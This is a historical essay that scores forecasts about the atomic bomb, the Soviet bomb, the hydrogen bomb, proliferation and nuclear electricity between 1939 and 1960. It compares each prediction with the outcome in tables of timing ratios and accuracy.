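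Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that a "super-bomb" could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite, and that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. They were right about the city, but their estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235, about 600 grams, was about 80 times too low. A bare sphere needs around 50 kilograms. Their energy estimate was about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's energy, and the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls it very conservative. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, a later reworking of the calculation, finds the mass far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound.

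The estimate was too low mainly because Frisch and Peierls had to guess how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and they guessed too high. Nobody had enough uranium-235 to measure it. The error made a bomb look easier to build than it was. The British might have pressed on even if the two men had written 50 kilograms, since that was still a small fraction of the tons that people had imagined. But a plant to make half a kilogram was much easier to propose in the middle of a war, and the estimate influenced the British before anyone could correct it.

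### The official estimates

Thomson, who had thought a bomb improbable in 1939, chaired the committee, code-named MAUD, that took up the memorandum. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941). By July 1941 they had concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing £5 million (about $20 million) could make enough for three bombs a month. Industrial firms thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, if no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

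The committee illustrated the effect of 1,800 tons with a real explosion. In 1917 a ship carrying about 2,600 tons of explosives blew up in the harbour at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and destroyed almost everything within three quarters of a mile. The comparison gave a fair idea of the damage an atomic bomb would do, even though the Hiroshima bomb released about eight times the energy that the committee forecast. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only as the cube root of the energy, so eight times the energy only doubles the distance. At Hiroshima the destruction was nearly complete for about a mile.

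The committee also expected the complete weapon to be light enough for a bomber, correcting Szilard's mistake, although it allowed for little more than a ton and the real bomb weighed four times that. It underestimated the cost. The plant that the United States built to separate uranium by the committee's preferred method cost about $500 million, 25 times the British estimate. The committee also claimed that its explosive would be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosive for the same energy. By the end of August 1945 the Americans had spent $2 billion and set off three bombs, with a combined energy of roughly 60,000 tons of TNT. That is over $30,000 for the energy of a ton of TNT, which itself cost a few hundred dollars at most. This comparison is harsh, because the factories went on to make many more bombs, but the committee was writing about bombs for use in that war.

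In the United States, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had moved more slowly. In its first report, in May 1941, it said that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the committee's second report, of 11 July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research. He received a draft of the British report a few days later. In October he told Roosevelt about the British conclusions, and the committee met again with more definite questions about the bomb's chances, effect, timing and cost.

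Arthur Compton, whose measurements had helped to overturn Millikan's theory of cosmic rays, chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee. In November it reported that bringing together enough uranium-235 would produce a bomb, and called this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The committee estimated that the amount needed could hardly be less than 2 kilograms or more than 100, and that each kilogram would release as much energy as 300 tons of TNT. With every possible effort, it wrote, bombs might be available in significant quantity in three or four years. It expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, and everything else around $30 million.

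Apart from the costs, this was an excellent forecast. The range for the mass was very wide, but the committee explained why, and the true figure fell within it. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. At the forecast 300 tons of TNT per kilogram, it would have released the energy of 19,000 tons, and it actually released about 15,000. The bomb exploded three years and nine months after the report.

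The Academy's committee was less sure how much of the energy would do damage. A British physicist, G. I. Taylor, had reportedly treated all of it as destructive. The Americans thought such a fast explosion would waste most of its energy as heat, and counted only a tenth as destructive. In an atomic explosion in the air, about half the energy goes into the blast, which is between the two estimates. Both committees overestimated lasting radioactivity, at least for the bombs of 1945. The British expected the area to stay dangerous to life for a long time, and the Americans thought radioactivity might matter as much as the explosion. The bombs burst high above Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which limited the fallout, and people returned to live in both cities.

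Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. He pointed out that it forecast a weaker bomb, a longer wait and a much higher cost than the British had, and suggested that this was because some hard-headed engineers had served on the committee with the physicists. His explanation is plausible, because the two committees roughly agreed on the physics, and the American forecast improved on the British one most in its date, which depended on how long it would take to build a kind of factory that had never existed.

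Bush's later reports to the president were more hopeful at first. In March 1942 he wrote that the bomb now looked more powerful than it had in November, that it would need less material, and that it might be finished in 1944. He was right about the power, but the new estimate of the material was further from the true figure than the old one. In December 1942, two weeks after Fermi's reactor first ran, he reported a small chance of bombs by June 1944 and a good chance in the first half of 1945. By then he put the cost at about $400 million.

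| Estimate | Uranium-235 needed | Effect in tons of TNT | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About 0.6 kg | 1,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg | 1,800 | $20 million (plant only) | Material by end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | 300 per kg in energy, 30 per kg in damage | $80 million to $130 million | Late 1944 to late 1945 |
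| Bush, March 1942 | Less than in November | More than in November | Not stated | 1944 |
| Bush, December 1942 | Not stated | Not stated | $400 million | First half of 1945 |
| Outcome | About 50 kg for a bare sphere, 64 kg of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb | 15,000 | $2 billion | July and August 1945 |

The British forecast was the least accurate on timing. The British expected to wait about 29 months for the material and would have waited 48, so the ratio of actual to expected wait is 1.7, which is outside the limit. The ratio is 1.07 for the middle of the Academy's range, 1.4 for Bush's March 1942 forecast if "1944" means the middle of the year, and about 1.1 for his December 1942 forecast.

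Cost was the only thing that every official forecaster got badly wrong. Even in December 1942, after a chain reaction had been achieved and about two and a half years before the first bomb was ready, Bush's estimate was a fifth of the actual cost. Although physicists could calculate how a nucleus would behave, nobody could predict the problems that would arise in a building half a mile long.

### The bets at Los Alamos

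The first bomb used plutonium, which Louis Turner of Princeton had suggested in 1940 as a substitute for uranium-235. Before the test on 16 July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, ran a betting pool on its yield at a dollar a guess.

| Bettor | Guess in tons of TNT | Against 24,800 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey | 0 | Expected a failure |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 300 | 83 times too low |
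| George Kistiakowsky | 1,400 | 18 times too low |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 | 3.1 times too low |
| I. I. Rabi | 18,000 | 1.4 times too low |
| Edward Teller | 45,000 | 1.8 times too high |

Rabi won because the first measurements put the yield at about 18,600 tons. He had arrived late and taken the only number left, so his win is little evidence of good judgment. The US government later adopted a figure of 21,000 tons. In 2021 a Los Alamos team led by Hugh Selby used traces of fission products in the glassy debris to re-estimate the yield at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. Rabi would still win with that estimate. Bethe, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division and had the best claim to an informed guess, was off by slightly less than a factor of three using the government's figure and slightly more using the 2021 estimate.

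People bet for fun, and some of the guesses were surely jokes or attempts to avoid bad luck. But these people had designed the bomb, and even without Ramsey's zero their guesses differed by a factor of 150. They understood the mechanism well enough to know how much energy the plutonium contained, but not what fraction would be released before the bomb blew itself apart. They could measure that fraction only by setting off a bomb.

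Most forecasters also underestimated the bomb's yield. In 1939, before anyone understood how a bomb would work, guesses ranged from Churchill's, that it would be about as powerful as an ordinary explosive, to Laurence's, that it would blow a hundred-mile hole. After Frisch and Peierls made their calculation, the wild overestimates disappeared from serious work, but cautious underestimates continued for five years. Part of the reason may be that underestimating an explosion does less harm to an official's reputation than overestimating it.

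The table below scores the main forecasts. It leaves out social magnitude because few of these forecasters estimated it. The MAUD Committee did expect "decisive results in the war", but historians still disagree about how far the bombs caused Japan's surrender.

| Forecast | Direction | Technical magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, January 1939 (bombs and radioactive elements) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
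| Szilard, January 1939 (power would not pay) | Wrong | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fermi, early 1939 (chain reaction; remembered) | Leaned wrong, at 10 percent | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| Thomson, April 1939 | Even odds on power, leaned wrong on a bomb | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bohr, April 1939 | Wrong | Wrong about the effort | Not stated | Right |
| Tamm, 1939 (remembered) | Right | Near | Not stated | Right |
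| Laurence, May 1939 | Right | Wrong | Not stated | Right |
| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Right for a bomb, wrong for aircraft | Right for the damage | Not stated | Right |
| Churchill, August 1939 | Wrong | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Right | Wrong | Not stated | Right |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Right | Near | Wrong | Right |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
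| Bush, March 1942 | Right | Not stated | Right | Right |
| Bush, December 1942 | Right | Not stated | Right | Right |

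## 1945 to 1960: forecasts about the spread, growth and use of nuclear weapons

The bombs of August 1945 ended the argument about whether anyone could build an atomic weapon. People then asked who would build the next ones, how powerful they could become and whether anyone would use them again. Forecasters understood the physics well, but the answers also depended on what governments decided.

### The first Soviet bomb

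The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima, and kept the test secret. According to Burr (2009), an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris on a flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September, and President Truman told the public about the explosion on 23 September.

Some of the best-informed Americans had said from the start that their monopoly would end. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his colleague, the chemist James Conant, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson about the limits of secrecy and the danger of an arms race. They wanted to rid senior officials of the idea that the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) told Truman that no other nation could reach the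 American position for some years, but that the United States could not hold it indefinitely. Truman may not have been persuaded. The website War on the Rocks reports that he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

The best early forecast was in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard. In June, a month before the first test, they wrote that other nations might need three or four years after the bomb was first demonstrated to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even. They noted that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They also doubted that anyone could monopolize uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits.

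General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay on these forecasts, the historian Gordin finds that Groves gave three ranges in three months. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime effort. In October he told a House committee that a great power would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up.

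In November Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, and more likely 20. With a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, it could do so in five to seven. When the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked if this was a guess, Groves agreed that it was, but said that nobody had a better basis for guessing and that the true figure might even be 40 to 50 years. He also assured the senators that "in any case" the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and nine months later, in August 1949.

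The table measures each forecast from the day it was made to August 1949, except for the forecast by Franck and colleagues, who counted from the first demonstration. Where a forecaster gave a range, the ratio uses its midpoint, unless the forecaster preferred one end.

| Forecast | Expected wait or date | Timing ratio | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3 to 4 years | 1.16 | Right |
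| Groves, September 1945 | 7 to 10 years | 0.46 | Wrong |
| Groves, October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 0.31 | Wrong |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 years | 0.64 | Wrong |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 0.19 | Wrong |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | 2 years | 1.86 | Wrong |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, March 1946 | 5 years | 0.69 | Right |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | 5 to 20 years | 0.28 | Wrong |
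| US intelligence, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 0.55 | Wrong |
| Arthur Compton, May 1948 | At least 4 years | 0.33 or less | Wrong |
| US intelligence, July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 0.23 | Wrong |
| British intelligence, July 1948 | January 1951 | 0.45 | Wrong |
| William Laurence, November 1948 | About 4 years | 0.20 | Wrong |
| US intelligence, 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 | 0.004 | Wrong |

Only Franck's group and Vandenberg expected the bomb earlier than it came. Vandenberg changed his mind within months, writing in April 1946 that the secret would probably last no more than five years.

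The score for the Acheson-Lilienthal report is a little harsh, because its forecast covered more than a first Soviet test. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote the report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department. They predicted that in five to twenty years the American position would have "changed profoundly", while other nations caught up or went ahead.

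Acheson, Bush, Conant, Groves and the lawyer John McCloy all signed the covering letter, which said there was "serious doubt" whether any nation except Britain and Canada could carry out a five-year programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years and five months later. Bush and Conant had been right that the monopoly would end, but the letter they signed greatly understated how quickly that could happen.

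### Why the estimates were too long

Groves based his forecast mainly on the industrial work required. He told the senators that the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had used more than 10,000 subcontractors, and that perhaps half of them needed special know-how. Some of that know-how had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. He did not think forced labour could replace it, because he believed prisoners could shovel dirt but would sabotage anything complicated.

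He had another reason, which he could not give in public. Gordin writes that an Anglo-American trust under Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful.

Gordin argues that Groves identified the right obstacles. The shortage of uranium and the ruined state of Soviet industry slowed the project more than the physics did. Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could strip factories from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population. This is persuasive, but Groves also misjudged how far the Soviets had got. He told the Senate he had no sign that any country had gone beyond talk and laboratory work. But Soviet scientists had returned to the subject in 1943, after the battle of Stalingrad, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, and Stalin had ordered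 an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima.

American intelligence analysts had better evidence than Groves and still came to the wrong conclusion. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that they learned a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to help extract uranium metal from ore, and each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium.

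In June 1947 the analysts wrote that rail shipping records pointed to two large Soviet plutonium reactors. But geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply them. The analysts trusted the surveys over the records and decided that the programme must be going badly. They put the earliest possible date for a bomb at January 1950. The surveys were out of date, because by 1946 the Soviets were mining new deposits in the Urals.

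After that their forecasts got worse. In October 1946 they had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) reached the same conclusion a year later. Burr notes that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

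The ratio falls so steeply in these cases because the analysts kept the same date while the actual wait got shorter. If they had named mid-1953 in August 1945, the ratio would have been 0.52, still a clear error, but a moderate one. Hillenkoetter told Congress that his agency had been off by only "a few months", which was fair for the earliest date but quite wrong for the date he had called most probable.

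Gordin describes a similar habit among forecasters in general, who said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948. Many did not specify whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so they could keep the number without noticing that they had changed the forecast. Gordin also finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this was a bad guess. Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. But the members of Franck's committee worked in the same laboratory and did much better, so access to secrets cannot fully explain why these estimates were too long.

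Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the US Air Force as the only institution to get the date right. Gordin attributes the Air Force's forecast to self-interest. The Air Force would carry the bombs, so an early Soviet bomb made it more important, while the Navy had reason to prefer a late one. An institution that predicts early dates out of self-interest will sometimes be right.

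### How much difference did the spies make?

The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but none of these forecasters openly took them into account. Steury finds that American analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

If that is right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without the spies. Szilard's ratio would then be between 0.81 and 0.98, and that of Bethe and Seitz between 0.89 and 1.09, so these physicists would have judged closely how long the work would take a capable country alone. Franck and colleagues would do worse, at 1.45 to 1.74, which suggests that their forecast was accurate partly because of spies they did not know about. Even without the spies, Groves's preferred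 figure of 20 years would have a ratio below 0.3, and the July 1948 estimate of mid-1953 would still be wrong.

### The hydrogen bomb

Within weeks of Truman's announcement, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to build a much larger weapon powered by fusion. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which included Fermi, Rabi and Conant. Its members all advised against an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too.

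The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, but wrote that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It added that only a test explosion, not calculations, could show whether a design worked.

In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States set off its first large fusion explosion at Enewetak, in the Pacific, on 1 November 1952, three years after the report. That device used liquid deuterium and weighed about 74 metric tons with its refrigeration equipment, which made it too heavy to be a practical weapon. But in March 1954 the United States tested a solid-fuel device that led directly to bombs for aircraft. Both tests took place within the committee's five years. "Within five years" is a limit, not an expected date, so we count the timing as right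 without calculating a ratio.

The committee was also right about the size of the explosion. It expected one some hundreds of times as powerful as existing fission bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles. The 1952 explosion released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. If the damaged area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy, an explosion that size would destroy about 370 square miles of a city built like Hiroshima.

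The committee was wrong about the mechanism. It expected a fission bomb to heat a small amount of tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that has to be made in a reactor, which would fuse and ignite a larger mass of deuterium. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that this would take far more tritium than expected, and that the deuterium would probably stop burning. Early in 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller found the design used in the bombs that worked, in which radiation from the fission bomb squeezes a separate container of fusion fuel to a high density before it ignites.

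The committee was therefore right about the date, although nobody had yet thought of the design that was eventually used. Luck was only part of the reason. The members knew that their own design was doubtful, and by specifying an "imaginative" attack they were partly counting on someone to find a better one. They also gave this estimate even though a lower one would have helped their case against the project.

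Their forecast about the Soviet Union was less accurate. The six members of the majority wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb.

### War, or a world government

Franck and colleagues expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration, and they were right to within about two weeks. They also expected that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy over ten square miles of a city. By 1952 the United States had the Mark 7, which weighed about three quarters of a ton and could release as much energy as 61,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy about 12 square miles of a city.

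They were equally right that scientists could not promise a defence. Groves agreed, telling the Senate that a defender would have to stop every bomb and that he saw no prospect of doing so. No country has since built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack.

Franck and colleagues concluded from these facts that only an international authority strong enough to prevent war, or at least a specific agreement to bar a nuclear arms race, could turn nations away from "a path which must lead to total mutual destruction". The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed one such agreement, under which an international agency would own all the dangerous materials and plants. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The arms race continued, but it has not led to total mutual destruction.

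Other writers thought a partial agreement would not be enough. The book that included Bethe and Seitz's article was called *One World or None*, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell put a date on that idea in a 1950 essay. He wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, with the survivors reduced to barbarism, or with the whole world under a single government that held all the major weapons.

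None of these things had happened by the end of 2000. Russell's exception for unforeseeable events does not apply, because other people had already foreseen what happened instead. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars, since a country that expected retaliation would not attack. Churchill told the House of Commons in March 1955 that safety might prove to be "the sturdy child of terror". The great powers have so far avoided a nuclear war, as he thought they might, but historians still disagree about how much of this is due to fear and how much to luck.

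Wells in 1914 and Soddy in 1915 had forecast atomic war before anyone knew how to make a bomb. Forecasters from 1945 to 1960 knew far more about the weapons, but that knowledge gave them little advantage in predicting whether governments would use the bomb.

### How many countries?

Bethe and Seitz considered which countries could build a bomb if they tried, and named the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina (or a group of South American countries), Sweden and Switzerland. The first three built one, though France took until 1960 and China until 1964. Sweden and Switzerland studied the idea for years, then gave it up.

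By 1960 many people expected the number of nuclear powers to grow quickly. In a televised debate that October, John F. Kennedy said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations, including China, would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, but it was only the fifth country to do so. Four countries already had the bomb when he spoke, so the middle of his range, 15, implied about 11 new nuclear powers, and there was one. We therefore score the magnitude as wrong, even though the total of five is within a factor of three of 15. However, "a nuclear capacity" might mean only the ability to build a bomb, which several more countries had.

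Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge them. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The forecasters were mostly right that the knowledge would spread, but wrong to assume that countries able to build the bomb would want to. Some of those countries relied on an ally for protection, and most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

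### Snow's certainty, and how to score a warning

C. P. Snow, who had warned in 1939 that it would be difficult to exaggerate the power of an atomic bomb, made the most precise of these forecasts. In December 1960 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the world could accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop testing, and run some risk that a country would cheat. Otherwise, he said, it was certain that the arms race would speed up, that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within at most six years, and that some of those bombs would be "going off" within at most ten.

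China had the bomb in less than four years, but "several other states" did not follow. By the end of 1970, nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon except in tests.

Snow's forecast was conditional, and governments did some of what he asked. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. If warnings like his helped bring about these treaties, it seems unfair to mark him wrong because the disaster did not happen. But if we excuse every warning on these grounds, we can never judge one to be wrong.

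To judge whether a warning worked, we can check whether people took the step that the forecaster said was necessary. Nobody set up a world government, so Russell's warning can't have worked in the way he described, and he was wrong that there was no other way to survive. Snow's case is less clear, because people took only part of the step he said was necessary. Tests continued underground, and so did the arms race that he said would lead to disaster, with the American and Soviet stockpiles together growing from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to nearly 38,000 in 1970. We therefore score him as wrong that disaster was certain, though the treaties may have reduced the number of countries that built bombs.

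His confidence makes his forecast easier to judge. A forecaster who says that something is certain is wrong if it does not happen. When a forecaster gives a probability, as with Fermi's ten percent, a single outcome is much weaker evidence. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during it at between one in three and even. If he was right, the chance of a peaceful ending was between one half and two thirds, so peace was no surprise. Someone who put the chance of war at 1 percent would have given peace a 99 percent chance, which is about 1.5 to 2 times the chance Kennedy gave it. The peaceful ending favours that forecaster by the same factor, which is a reason to trust Kennedy's estimate only a little less.

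A longer record provides more evidence. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the chance of nuclear war were *p* every year, the chance of 81 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 44 percent |
| 2 percent | 19 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.02 percent |

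The record is therefore strong evidence against a steady risk of 5 percent a year or more, but it fits well with a risk of 1 percent a year, which would have made a nuclear war by now slightly more likely than not. The true risk was not steady, since much of it probably came during a few crises. The record is also biased toward low estimates of the risk, because a sufficiently destructive war would have left few people to make them.

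The scores below cover all of this period's forecasts except those about the date of the Soviet atomic bomb. "Magnitude" means the power of the weapons or the number of countries that had them.

| Forecast | Direction | Magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 (arms race and larger bombs) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 (destruction unless nations agree) | Wrong so far | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong so far |
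| Groves, 1945 (no complete defence) | Right so far | Not stated | Not stated | Right |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 (hydrogen bomb) | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| General Advisory Committee majority, 1949 (Soviet hydrogen bomb) | Leaned wrong | Not stated | Leaned wrong | Not stated |
| Russell, 1950 | Wrong | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong |
| Churchill, 1955 | Right so far | Not stated | Not stated | Disputed |
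| Kennedy, 1960 | Right for China | Wrong | Right for China | Not stated |
| Snow, 1960 (spread of weapons; conditional) | Right for China, wrong for several others | Wrong | Right for China | Not stated |
| Snow, 1960 (bombs going off; conditional) | Wrong, with the condition half met | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong |

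## 1945 to 1960: forecasts of the date, cost and amount of nuclear electricity

Anyone forecasting nuclear electricity needed to know about prices as well as physics, because a nuclear power station has to compete with coal, oil and hydropower, whereas a government that wants a bomb can pay whatever it costs.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, had helped direct the bomb project. Soon after the war, he asked eight experts at a manufacturers' congress in New York how long it would take to develop a 100,000-kilowatt atomic power plant that could compete with coal at $15 a ton. According to Time, their answers were "almost as varied as any eight men-in-the-street".

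To score the answers, we need a date for the first such plant. The best candidate is the summer of 1960, when the 180,000-kilowatt Dresden plant near Chicago went into service. Time reported that its owner expected it to produce power for about 7.5 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), about the same as the company's newest coal plants. This milestone is different from the first nuclear electricity, in 1951, and from the point when reactors supplied a large share of the world's power, in the early 1980s.

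Conant's coal price of $15 a ton was high, which makes the test easier to pass. In 1946 power companies on the American East Coast were paying about $7. A ton of coal yields about 2,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the higher price adds about 3.5 mills per kilowatt-hour and would have brought the cost of coal power to at least 11 mills. Dresden's owner had left $15 million of research out of his figure. Spreading that sum over the plant's life adds about 2 mills and brings the total to 9.5, which is still less than the cost of coal power at Conant's price.

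The congress took place in 1945 or 1946, since Groves attended as head of the Manhattan Project, a post he held until the end of 1946. The ratios below use 14.5 years, counted from the start of 1946.

| Expert | Answer | Timing ratio | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, Manhattan Project | Decades, not years | 0.73 or less | Too vague to score |
| George Felbeck, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals | 15 to 25 years | 0.73 | Right |
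| Charles Thomas, Monsanto Chemical | 10 years, if scientists started at once | 1.45 | Right |
| P. C. Keith, Hydrocarbon Research | 10 years, if scientists started at once | 1.45 | Right |
| John Wheeler, Princeton | 3 to 10 years | 2.2 | Wrong |
| Crawford Greenewalt, Du Pont | Speculation: perhaps 3 years, perhaps 10, perhaps longer | – | Not stated |
| James White, Tennessee Eastman | "Many days" | – | Not stated |
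| William Laurence, New York Times | It depends | – | Not stated |

Thomas and Keith pass only narrowly. The Yankee plant in Massachusetts, another early American station of more than 100,000 kilowatts, reached full power in June 1961, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A Yankee Success Story in Pictures*. That date would make their ratio 1.54, just outside the limit. A stricter test would use the date when nuclear power could beat coal at the price Americans actually paid. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which its owner chose because it expected lower costs than coal, began commercial operation in December 1969. On that test Felbeck is still right, with a ratio of 1.2, and the ten-year answers are clearly wrong.

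Felbeck was an engineer who had managed construction of a uranium separation plant, while Wheeler was a theorist who had worked out the physics of fission with Bohr. Engineers had also improved the American forecast of the bomb's date in 1941. Groves, however, gave too much weight to industrial obstacles when he forecast the Soviet bomb, although the same habit helped him much more when he forecast nuclear electricity.

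### Always two years off

The government's first promise was much bolder. In 1946 the Manhattan District, the army organization that had built the bomb, said it would have a trial power station ready to test within two years. By 1948 nobody had built it, and Time quoted Robert Oppenheimer's complaint: "It seems as though every reactor is always two years off."

The first plant that fits the promise is Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho, which generated electricity in December 1951, so the timing ratio is about 2.7. The Oak Ridge reactor that lit a bulb in 1948 does not count because engineers built it during the war to make plutonium.

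The chemist Farrington Daniels designed the promised plant. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), describes how it stalled. In 1947 the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory decided to withdraw, and the laboratory's research director left. In June Daniels wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that more study would lead to a better reactor, but that his present design was the quickest way to learn how to build others. In July the commission told him that a research reactor had priority and that it could not say when it would authorize a power reactor, but it let him go on testing components. Daniels was relieved, but an AEC official wrote of having "an uneasy feeling that an evil day has been postponed".

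The delay was partly due to the government wanting bombs and few people in Congress pressing for power stations. In early 1949, as the AEC's first director of reactor development prepared to take up his post, Time noted that not a single kilowatt of atomic energy had gone to practical peacetime use.

Oppenheimer himself made the best forecast of the period. Oppenheimer (1947), in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, gave a United Nations committee separate estimates for three stages:

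- **Demonstration:** usable electricity from a reactor within five years, and possibly much sooner. The Idaho reactor produced it after four years and eight months.
- **Special uses:** in about ten years, and certainly less than twenty, reactors might do jobs for which cost did not matter, such as running a station near the North Pole or propelling ships. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, after nearly eight years. In 1960 the US Army installed a reactor at a base under the Greenland ice.
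- **General supply:** 30 to 50 years before atomic energy could add substantially to the world's power. If "substantially" means a tenth of the world's electricity, this took about 35 years.

He was right about the dates of all three. The last result does not depend much on the threshold. The ratio would also pass with a threshold of about 5 percent of the world's electricity, which reactors supplied by the mid-1970s, or about 15 percent, which they supplied by the mid-1980s.

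Oppenheimer's reasoning was less accurate. He thought the main constraint would be fuel. Uranium-235 is scarce, and the rest of natural uranium has to turn into plutonium before it is much use as fuel, so reactors would have to make most of their own. Physics limits how quickly a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, can increase its stock of fuel. Oppenheimer said one could work out the time scale from the fundamental constants of nature.

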